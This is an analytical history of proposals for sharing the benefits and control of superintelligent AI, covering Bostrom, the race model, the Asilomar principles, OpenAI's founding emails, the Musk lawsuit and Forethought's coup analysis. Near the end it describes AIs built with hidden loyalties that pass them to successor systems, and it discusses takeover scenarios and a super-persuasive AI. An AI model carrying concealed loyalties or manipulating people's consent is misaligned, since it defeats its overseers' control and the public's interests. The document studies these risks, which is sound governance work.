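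For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and changed some of the passages they disagreed with. The company wrote that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. But it decided which changes to adopt, and the people it surveyed cannot stop it from changing the Spec again.

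## Bostrom's case for serving all of humanity, 2003 to 2017

Bostrom's two agency problems arise for any sponsor, however selfish. More than ten years before he described them, he argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, and that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of its help.

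Bostrom warned that developers might give a superintelligence "the more limited goal of serving only some small group", such as themselves or whoever commissioned the work. He listed this alongside honest mistakes, such as a well-meaning team accidentally building a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. In the same year, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that builders with selfish aims would fail anyway. Bostrom thought it plausible that a superintelligence could want only to serve one particular person and have no wish to rebel, whereas Wiener had doubted that such a servant was possible.

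Another argument in the paper makes the warning more serious than Bostrom said. Like Yudkowsky, he thought a superintelligence would protect its top goal from change, so a friendly one would stay friendly. But by the same reasoning, a superintelligence built to serve three founders would go on serving them.

Bostrom also argued that generosity would be easy. If a superintelligence could provide enormous benefits, even a tiny share would give a person a very long and very good life, so making sure everyone got some would matter more than how people divided the benefits. He returned to this argument in 2014, 2016 and 2025.

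### Letting the AI find the right goal

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that a project has solved the control problem and can give its AI any goal it likes. He thought the project should not simply give the AI its own values. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong about ethics. Ordinary opinion has a poor record too, since sixteenth-century Parisians burned cats for entertainment and slavery was still widespread 150 years ago. A project that locked in its present values would probably lock in some serious mistakes. Bostrom preferred what he called indirect normativity, in which the builders describe a method for finding the goal and the AI, which reasons better than they do, applies that method.

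Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was Bostrom's main example, and he liked it for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky, including that it leaves room for moral progress and might reduce conflict between groups. He imagined a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would be happy with a compromise in which girls go to school only until ninth grade, but both could accept CEV because each expects that a better-informed humanity would agree with him. Like Yudkowsky's story about al-Qaeda, this works only while neither knows the result.

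Bostrom considered combining CEV with "incentive wrapping", in which the AI's goal includes rewards for people who help bring about a good outcome. This might win the project allies, but it would give up some of the equality that makes CEV attractive to everyone else.

The alternative was to tell the AI to do what is morally right and let it work out what that is. Nobody would then have to decide whose wishes count. The AI would also do the right thing if extrapolated humanity wanted something terrible, as the selfish 80% do in Yudkowsky's example. But there may be no moral facts for it to find, or the words "morally right" may not have a clear enough meaning. Builders could have the AI fall back on CEV or shut down in either case.

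It is harder to guard against a moral answer that is correct but bad for us. Suppose that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence might then turn all the matter it could reach, including our bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom considered a milder instruction, to do what CEV prefers among the actions that morality permits, but if morality requires the most pleasure possible, it permits nothing less. He was therefore inclined to set aside the Milky Way for humans and devote the rest, about a hundred billion galaxies, to maximizing pleasure. He accepted that preferring this means not always putting morality first.

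Readers argued about this galaxy in the comments on *Superintelligence 24*, part of Katja Grace's online reading group on the book (2015). One was shocked that the mathematician Olle Häggström, as the reader understood him, thought it would be monstrous to keep the galaxy. The reader replied that if people had managed to fill more than 99.9% of the universe with good things, it would be inhuman to refuse them a garden of their own. Another liked the division but said that someone who thinks suffering counts for more than any happiness might still see a galaxy full of noble struggle as bad in itself, however far away it is.

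An AI that aimed at moral rightness would not serve anyone's will, so no owner could use it for his own ends. But people would also lose their only means of checking it, which is to compare what it does with what they want. If it said that morality required the end of humanity, we could not tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or misunderstood the instruction. Coherent extrapolated volition is hard to check too, but people at least know something about what they want.

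### The common good principle

In chapter 14, Bostrom argued that if several projects are close to building a superintelligence and the first will get most of the benefit, each may neglect safety to win. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a summary from the same reading group, he expected collaboration to make projects safer, reduce the damage from conflict, spread ideas about safety and lead to fairer outcomes. He also counted slower progress as a benefit, because it would leave more time to think. In 2003 he had recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect us from other dangers, such as terrorists with nanotechnology.

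Bostrom thought rivals might agree on a fair division more easily than one would expect, because most people benefit less from each extra unit of wealth. A second house, for example, adds less to a person's life than the first. He recognised that this might change if money could buy more years of life. At present rich people run out of time to enjoy what they buy, but with longer lives they might go on wanting more money.

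Rivals can agree most easily while nobody knows who will win, but at that stage few people think the subject is important. Bostrom therefore suggested a common good principle that rivals could adopt at once. It holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

A company could apply it through what Bostrom called a windfall clause. The company would pay out profits in the usual way up to some very high limit, say a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above the limit equally among all people. Bostrom thought this would cost a company practically nothing, because its profits were very unlikely to reach the limit. States could make a similar promise about any output above, say, 90% of the world's total.

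The cost depends heavily on when the company signs. As an invented example, suppose success would bring in $10 trillion a year. Humanity would then receive $9 trillion of that, or a little over $1,100 for each of eight billion people.

| Company's chance of success when it signs | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $9 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $900 million |
| 1 in 100 | $90 billion |

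The clause costs a company almost nothing while success is unlikely, but becomes very expensive as success nears. This supports Bostrom's advice to start early, but it also means that the companies whose promises matter most have the strongest reason not to make them. Bostrom hoped voluntary promises would come first, followed by laws and treaties with more exact requirements.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, agreed with much of this but thought it relied too heavily on the assumption of sudden progress. A secret, heavily guarded international project makes less sense if building AI is a long, gradual process. He also doubted that safety always slows a project, since customers may prefer careful companies, and AIs that work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful.

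One reader, a software developer, worried about an international project for a different reason. The developer thought the best software comes from small teams who know each other well and work in one office, and suggested that one such team write the AI while outside teams study its work. Any outside team that found an error would take over the job. This would give the outsiders a strong reason to look for errors, but it might also give the first team a reason to hide them.

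### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already worked out when a race would lead teams to neglect safety. Their model has *n* teams, and each has these quantities:

- its capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely
- the safety level *s* that it chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety
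- its enmity *e* towards every other team, from 0 to 1, which is the same for all of them

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

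Suppose a team can win only by cutting its safety to 50%, and that otherwise a rival will win with 90% safety. Winning is worth 0.5 to the team, and letting the rival win is worth 0.9(1 − *e*). At *e* = 1, letting the rival win is worth 0, so the team cuts its safety and wins. At *e* = 0.1 it is worth 0.81, so the team does better by losing. The two options are equally good when *e* is about 0.44.

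In the full model, every team chooses its safety while expecting the others to do the same, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/*n*. The teams choose the level of safety at which the gain and the loss are equal, *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if this is 1 or more.

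The authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

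Less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. A larger µ lowers the risk because skill and luck then matter more than cutting corners. With two completely hostile teams that know neither team's capability, the risk falls from 50% to zero when µ rises from 1 to 2. More teams can make the race safer if µ is large and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

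Armstrong and his co-authors found it surprising that the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's progress. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader has more reason to hurry when it sees a rival close behind. This is a problem for proposals to make AI safer through openness, such as Hibbard's, because inspections and published designs also show rivals how close they are. Armstrong and his co-authors noted that secrecy, however, makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

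The model is very simple. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, that every team hates every other equally, and that nothing lies between success and disaster. It leaves out everyone who is not racing, so a team that succeeds and then enslaves the rest of the world still counts as a success. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit real races and was most useful for testing assumptions. It is better evidence of whether each factor raises or lowers risk than of how large any risk is.

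Still, it gives selfish teams a reason to care about the common good principle. A team can more easily accept losing to a rival that will share the benefits, so a promise to share lowers *e*. The paper suggested lowering *e* by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

### The Asilomar principles

The common good principle reached a wider group in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI at Asilomar in California. The organisers drew up a list of principles from earlier reports, and the participants discussed and revised them in small groups. The organisers then surveyed the participants and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported. Thousands of people later signed the list.

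Three of them concern who should benefit. Under the shared benefit principle, AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible, and under the shared prosperity principle, people should widely share the wealth it creates. The last, the common good principle, is almost the same as Bostrom's but adds that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

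In the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), one contributor argued that the timing of the benefits matters because people who get the best decision-making tools first could use them to become richer still or to keep a dictatorship in power. If AI also helped them live much longer, the world would lose one of its oldest ways of redistributing power, the deaths of powerful people.

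The agreement of 90% of a large group of experts on a principle about superintelligence is impressive, but they had all accepted an invitation to a conference on beneficial AI, and they could agree partly because the wording is loose. The principle leaves open which ideals are widely shared and who decides whether a project serves them. A company could sell its AI to the highest bidder and still claim to be working for the benefit of all. The principle also binds nobody. California's legislature endorsed the list in 2018, but its resolution gave companies no new duties.

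### Shares for everyone, decisions for whom?

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016, revised until 2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn tried to be more specific without choosing a political side. For example, they asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change the amount of equality that anyone already favours, rather than arguing for a particular amount. They compared this to a vector field, a map with an arrow at every point. Socialists and libertarians start at different points, but their arrows may point in the same direction.

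They reached three conclusions about how to divide the benefits. First, everybody should get some share, because everybody bears the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die if a project goes wrong, and nobody has asked for her consent, so fairness requires that she gain something if the project succeeds.

Second, they wanted what they called "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If an extremely rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, whether it gave anything at all would matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. The same applies to other aims that cost little and that hardly anyone opposes, such as better treatment of animals. A ruler who cares only slightly about animals may allow factory farming while the country is poor, but could easily afford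 to end it once the country is rich.

Bostrom and his coauthors calculated that the world could pay everyone $40,000 a year with 5% of its output if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. That would take about six doublings, or roughly 200 years at the pace of the last century. They cited an estimate by Hanson that the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence. A single state would need an economy nearly 4,000 times the size of the whole world's in 2017 to provide everyone with the same income using 0.1% of its output.

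Third, they wanted some continuity, so that wealth and power would not suddenly end up with a few people or change hands at random. Nobody yet knows who will build a superintelligence, so most people would gain from a kind of insurance in which the winner pays the losers. They argued that the same is true of power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

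Their requirements for decision-making were that whoever governs the transition be wise, understand the technology, and reason from first principles when old assumptions no longer hold. They also wanted this body to be able to act quickly worldwide, or else to slow AI down until the body could decide, and to adapt laws and norms to new conditions.

One such norm is consent. The authors imagined a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Someone's agreement would then no longer show that a deal was fair, and people might need an AI guardian to approve it, much as a parent signs for a child. They also thought political participation might lose much of its practical value if a superintelligence understood people's interests better than voters did. They suggested that wanting to take part might even come to seem "quaint and perverse".

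None of these requirements gives the people affected a vote. The paper does note that legitimacy and accountability are widely valued and that some norms may need more protection than before, but an unelected committee that acted wisely and quickly could meet all the requirements on process. The girl in Azerbaijan would have a right to benefits and some control over her own life, but no say in what the AI does to the world.

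### How cheap generosity would be

Whether sharing is such a small sacrifice for the winner depends on what the winner wants. Suppose one person ends up with 1,000 galaxies and considers giving one to the rest of humanity.

| What the winner wants | Cost of giving away one galaxy |
|---|---|
| A long and comfortable life | Nothing noticeable |
| As much happiness as possible in the universe | 0.1% of the total, but still a whole galaxy's worth |
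| To be richer than everyone else | Very little, since nobody else comes close |
| To rule over everyone | Little, if the others get wealth but no power |
| To see certain people suffer | The whole aim, if those people get a good life |

The argument works well for wealth but badly for power. A dictator could give every citizen a palace and still make all the decisions. He would be epsilon-magnanimous, and nobody could stop him if he changed his mind. Bostrom and his co-authors allowed for this, writing that either many people with some influence or one extremely powerful but generous person could bring about such a future. Spreading influence among many people is much safer, because it doesn't depend on anyone's character.

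A winner who wants to fill the universe with happiness is a harder case than the table suggests. Sharing would reduce what she could achieve by only a thousandth, but once she has won, she gets nothing in return for it. Before the race is over, a promise to share could gain her far more than she would give up, because it makes her rivals less desperate. In the race model, suppose a team's enmity is 0.6 if its rival keeps everything and 0.3 if the rival shares. Letting the rival win with 90% safety is then worth 0.36 if the rival keeps everything and 0.63 if it shares, compared with 0.5 for winning at 50% safety. The promise changes the team's choice only if the team thinks there is at least a 52% chance that the rival will honor it.

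Few people would be so confident about a rival who was about to become all-powerful. A reader of *Superintelligence 28* wrote that everyone would support the common good principle before anyone had a superintelligence, but whoever gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it. A court can enforce a windfall clause against a company that still needs customers, staff and a bank account, but it can't do much against the holder of a decisive strategic advantage, which is the case where Bostrom's principle matters most.

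The winner could instead build the promise into the AI. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence whose goal is to help everyone would keep this goal even if its owner later regretted it. But the others would have to check the goal before the AI became too powerful to change, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do this. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considered AIs that could make unbreakable commitments and prove to each other that they had done so. This would make both promises and threats believable. For example, the AI that moved first could commit to refusing any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gains.

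### Shares in AI companies

Bostrom has since written about who should own advanced AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that ordinary companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and that people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules but promise not to seize the companies. He described this as an improved version of the present arrangement and said he was not strongly convinced of it.

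Bostrom compared it with a project owned by the American government, which would exclude the roughly 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the United States. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimated that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is about 0.90 to 0.92. For an American project in which every citizen had an equal stake, it would be about 0.96.

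This is a fair point against nationalisation, but the difference is not large, and both figures are close to the maximum. Bostrom accepted that the billions of people who cannot afford shares would have very little influence, and suggested that governments, charities and religious organisations could invest for them. He also argued that the realistic alternatives might give these people even less influence.

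Votes could be distributed more unequally than profits. In Bostrom's example of a single leading company, some shares carry one vote, some carry 10, and some, which might go to the founders, carry 1,000. If the founders held 1% of all shares, with 1,000 votes each, and the public held the other 99%, with one vote each, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom gave these vote counts only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely too. But a company could offer shares to the whole world in this way and still leave control with a few people.

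Bostrom deals with the problem of broken promises by relying on property rights, which courts and investors already know how to defend. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own part of the company and lose money if anyone seized it. The company could also put its computers in several countries, so that those countries could take them over if the United States broke its word, or it could add a mechanism for a group of countries to switch off important hardware together. His proposal is much better protected against a greedy government than against a greedy company, because the main check on the company is regulation by that same government.

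Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a different arrangement, modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. Several countries would develop AGI together, ideally with a monopoly, under rules that would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. This deals more directly with the danger of control by one group. Bostrom objects that such a body would take a long time to set up and would struggle to keep secrets, and that the people who now hold power might never agree to it.

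He also returned to his argument from 2003. If at least one slightly generous person ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives 0.1% of them to the people alive today, each of them will get about 10 solar systems. Some current investors in AI are probably that generous, which might suggest that it doesn't matter who owns the companies. Bostrom now gave several reasons to doubt this. The galaxies may not be available, people may behave differently after such a change, and some people want more than others have, however much they have themselves. Governments that fear falling behind may also take little comfort from a promise of distant stars, and he thought a shareholding might reassure them more. In Watson's interview *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, he again said that the economic gains should go to as many people as possible.

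Bostrom intended his ownership plan mainly for the years before full superintelligence. He thought people might need entirely new forms of government after that, and he hoped superintelligent advisers would help them choose.

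## OpenAI's founders on sharing AI and on control by one person, 2015 to 2017

Bostrom wanted the winner of the race to share the benefits, whereas OpenAI's founders hoped that nobody would win it outright. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, and many people thought it was far ahead. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that mostly became public through a later lawsuit.

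In June Altman suggested to Musk that they build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had such power seemed safest to him. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that required, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

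OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote in the press release, *OpenAI Announced* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The next day, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from the company's website. The copy now on the site (OpenAI, 2015) leaves out "safely".

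Three days before the announcement, Musk drafted a version in which AI would evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". That sounds a little like coherent extrapolated volition, because the AI would follow one collective wish. Altman's revision, sent about an hour later, dropped the phrase and kept the individual wills. The announcement contains no rules for how different people's AIs should treat one another, though Yudkowsky had warned in 2004 that anyone who starts with a separate AI for each person must also set such rules.

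### Many AIs to contain the bad ones

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning that month to the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes at length. Musk thought that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Altman promised that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, not just to a company like Google. Levy asked whether this would also help a villain, whom he called Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. He added that if Dr. Evil got hold of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, nothing could counteract it.

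Suppose 1,000 organisations have equally strong AIs and 50 of them mean harm. If strength adds up, the other 950 are together 19 times as strong as those 50. If there is only one AI and its owner is picked at random from the same 1,000, there is a 5% chance that the owner means harm and nobody can stop them. The argument depends on the AIs staying about equally capable and on defenders having time to respond.

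Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers, was more tentative in his interview with Fan (2015) for *Inside OpenAI*. He disliked the idea of a company monopolizing research that might become dangerous, because its incentives might not match what was good for humanity. Asked whether OpenAI was comfortable as a gatekeeper, he called this a "lesser evil" that was still bad. He said OpenAI would share its work by default but had no obligation to share everything, and in that sense its name was a misnomer. He also had the impression that Musk, who planned to work with the team about once a week, did not intend to tell them what to do.

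Karpathy took comfort from the history of the field, in which he saw fast but incremental progress and no sudden breakthroughs. Such progress would let many AIs stay close together in ability. But he also suspected that an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee would soon surpass human intelligence, because evolution had gone from chimp to human very quickly. In that case, the first AI to reach the chimp's level might get far ahead of the rest.

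### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, thought that Levy and the founders were worrying about the wrong villain. He argued that if anyone could control the first superintelligence, even Dr. Evil, that would already be better than we had reason to expect. He proposed thinking instead about a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first.

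Dr. Amoral's job is easier, so he would win a fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries while he is still testing them, Dr. Amoral can download them, run them on his supercomputer and skip the tests. Openness would therefore let the most careless person in the world determine how fast AI is developed.

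Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and starts building a ring around the sun a month later. He argued from evolution, which he said took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. AI researchers might likewise need only a few basic principles and then more hardware. After a hard takeoff, everybody's AIs would have no time to balance one another, and tests on the cow-level AI would not show how the superhuman one would behave.

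He also thought that a monopoly was less frightening than extinction. He reasoned that the government could break up a company that became too powerful, and that if Google did take over the world, its co-founder Larry Page might not be a worse ruler than some. This underestimates the danger, because a government is no protection if it has the AI itself, and a ruler with a decisive strategic advantage might never have to give up power, even if he ruled badly.

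The story also assumes that Dr. Amoral has a supercomputer big enough for human-level AI. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need computing on a large scale. This helps Hibbard's case for open-source AI if the fear is of a careless amateur, who probably couldn't get that much computing, but a careless company might have it.

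On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the emails sent Musk a link to the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever instead agreed that openness could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied to Sutskever's email with "Yup".

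Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Under Sutskever's reading, people would still get the benefits, but they would not have the AIs that were supposed to keep Dr. Evil in check. In March 2016 Brockman wrote to a magazine's fact-checker that many agents of similar ability could restrain a bad actor, and also that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But the AIs that others would most need to counterbalance are the most powerful ones, which are also the most likely to be too dangerous to share.

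### Openness and the leader's margin

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom separated the control problem from what he called the political problem, which is how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good. Openness might help with the political problem while making the control problem worse.

If every team has the same algorithms, the leader cannot be far ahead. Bostrom supposed that a team might need six months of safety work after finishing the rest of its AI, because some controls can only be designed for a finished system. A leader nine months ahead of its nearest rival could do this work with three months to spare. If published code had cut that lead to two months, the rival would finish an AI four months before the leader's was safe. A narrow lead also rules out safety measures that reduce performance, such as one that makes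 the AI run a hundred times slower.

Openness also increases the number of rivals, and there is danger if even one goes ahead without safeguards. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty. The 2013 race model had already given reasons to fear a close contest between many teams.

Bostrom's argument requires that a team can gain a decisive advantage in a period about as long as its lead over its rivals, though AI need not go from the level of a cow to superintelligence in a month. If AI improves gradually over decades, a careful team that falls six months behind may lose some customers and later catch up. He also allowed that openness in 2017 might do little harm if advanced AI was far off, since the information would have spread by then anyway. A project could start open and close later, as Sutskever had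 suggested privately, but Bostrom pointed out that a policy people can reverse is not a credible promise to share.

He doubted that many AIs would protect us from each other. Competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with us. If the AIs are copies of one published design, they may all have the same flaw. Attack may also be easier than defence, for example if a cheap engineered microbe can do damage that nobody can afford to prevent. In that case, the 950 well-meaning organisations can't protect anyone by outnumbering the other 50.

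Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI. But it doesn't make people equal. Once everybody has the code, those with the most computers have the advantage, and they are mostly people and governments that are already rich. He also thought openness made it harder to form a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. This might be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. He considered this difficulty a disadvantage of openness, because a divided world may be unable to stop disasters that any one of its members can cause. Someone who fears dictatorship more than these disasters could consider it an advantage.

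Bostrom did favour openness about a project's safety methods, goals and governance, which helps outsiders supervise it without helping rivals build a more powerful AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) had likewise asked which parts of the research should be open and which closed.

### The terms of 2017

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had a more immediate reason to doubt that sharing code would spread power. Sutskever had concluded that nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly, and he estimated that AGI might need up to $10 billion of hardware. According to OpenAI (2024), which published many of the emails while Musk was suing it, Musk and the others agreed they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. A company has shareholders and a board, so they had to decide who would control it.

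Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, summarised Brockman's and Sutskever's position for Musk on 28 August. They could accept him having nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, but they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Power had to be spread out after two or three years, whatever happened to the founders in the meantime. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

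The talks went on anyway. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares, which Zilis understood to be more or less non-negotiable. On 13 September he described a board on which he would appoint four members and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 members, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". He added that if everyone else on it was against him and the founders, "we should probably lose".

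Adding or removing a member would take the agreement of all but one of the existing members:

| Size of board | Musk's appointees | His share of votes | Votes needed to add a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 |

Musk's share of the board seats would fall to a quarter only if his own appointees let the board grow. With four of the seven votes, they could block every new member and keep their majority. These terms did not require him to give up control, though he may well have meant to.

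Sutskever and Brockman made a similar objection in a 20 September email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They feared he would change his mind about giving up control as the company got closer to AGI.

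In the email, Sutskever and Brockman then compared Musk with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The founders had set up OpenAI partly because they feared Hassabis, and Musk had complained in 2016 about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and Brockman shared the fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". For that reason, they wrote, the founders should not set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he wanted to. They did not accuse Musk of planning to become one.

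They were also uneasy about Altman. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and they asked how AGI connected to his "political goals". They had not raised the question of control sooner because they had been thinking about their shares, and they blamed themselves for this.

Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. He and Karpathy, who had moved to Tesla, argued that attaching OpenAI to Tesla was the only realistic way to pay for the work. The others refused, and Musk left the board in February. A year later, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the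 nonprofit.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024. He said Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity he had paid for. Legum's hostile report, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026), quotes Musk's testimony that he gave OpenAI $38 million of "essentially free funding", which it used to create an $800 billion company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* reports that he also told the court that having someone untrustworthy in charge of AI was a danger to the whole world. OpenAI answered that Musk had accepted a for-profit company as long as he controlled it, and was now trying to harm a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

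The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026) reports Altman's testimony of 12 May 2026. Altman recalled that Musk at one point asked for 90% of the shares, later asked for less but always for a controlling stake, and would not promise in writing to give up long-term control. When the others asked what would happen if he died, Musk said he had not thought about it much but that control might pass to his children. Altman told the jury that AGI should not be under one person's control "no matter how good their intents are". Sutskever gave a less sinister explanation for Musk's demands, saying Musk felt his other businesses had suffered when he gave up some control.

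The emails support Altman's account of the majority stake and of Musk's wish for initial control. The 90% figure and the remark about the children come from Altman's testimony as a defendant almost nine years later. Musk's lawyers questioned whether Altman himself could be trusted with such power. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that former board members and executives had testified about his alleged dishonesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. The board removed him in 2023, but he was soon chief executive again, so a formal power to dismiss the person in charge may not be enough either.

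On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that he had three years to claim breach of charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the verdict form shows the jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. A separate antitrust question was still open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

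All four founders agreed that AI should benefit humanity and that no one person should control it, but they could not agree on a structure because each proposal left someone in charge whom another founder did not trust. None of the proposals gave the public a vote. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI's "fiduciary duty should be to humanity", meaning that it should be bound to act in humanity's interest, as a trustee is bound to act for a beneficiary. A beneficiary can normally sue a bad trustee, but in this case the person who sued was Elon Musk, a rival billionaire, and he sued too late.

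Sutskever and Brockman could refuse Musk's terms because he needed them to build the AI. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual in it once it was on track to AGI.

### Coups and refusals

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, extends this worry from a company's staff to a whole country. It describes three ways AIs could replace the helpers people need to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs openly loyal to him. A developer could build secret loyalties into AIs that an army or government later relies on, and those AIs could pass the loyalties on to systems they help build. Or a few people in a leading project could keep its best AIs to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

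"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that developers train AIs not to help with coups, have outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions that can restrain one another. Sharing capabilities this way keeps part of OpenAI's 2015 idea that power should balance power. It does not require giving the AI to everyone, so it avoids much of the danger that Alexander and Bostrom saw in publication. Someone still has to choose the institutions, which might work together against everyone else.

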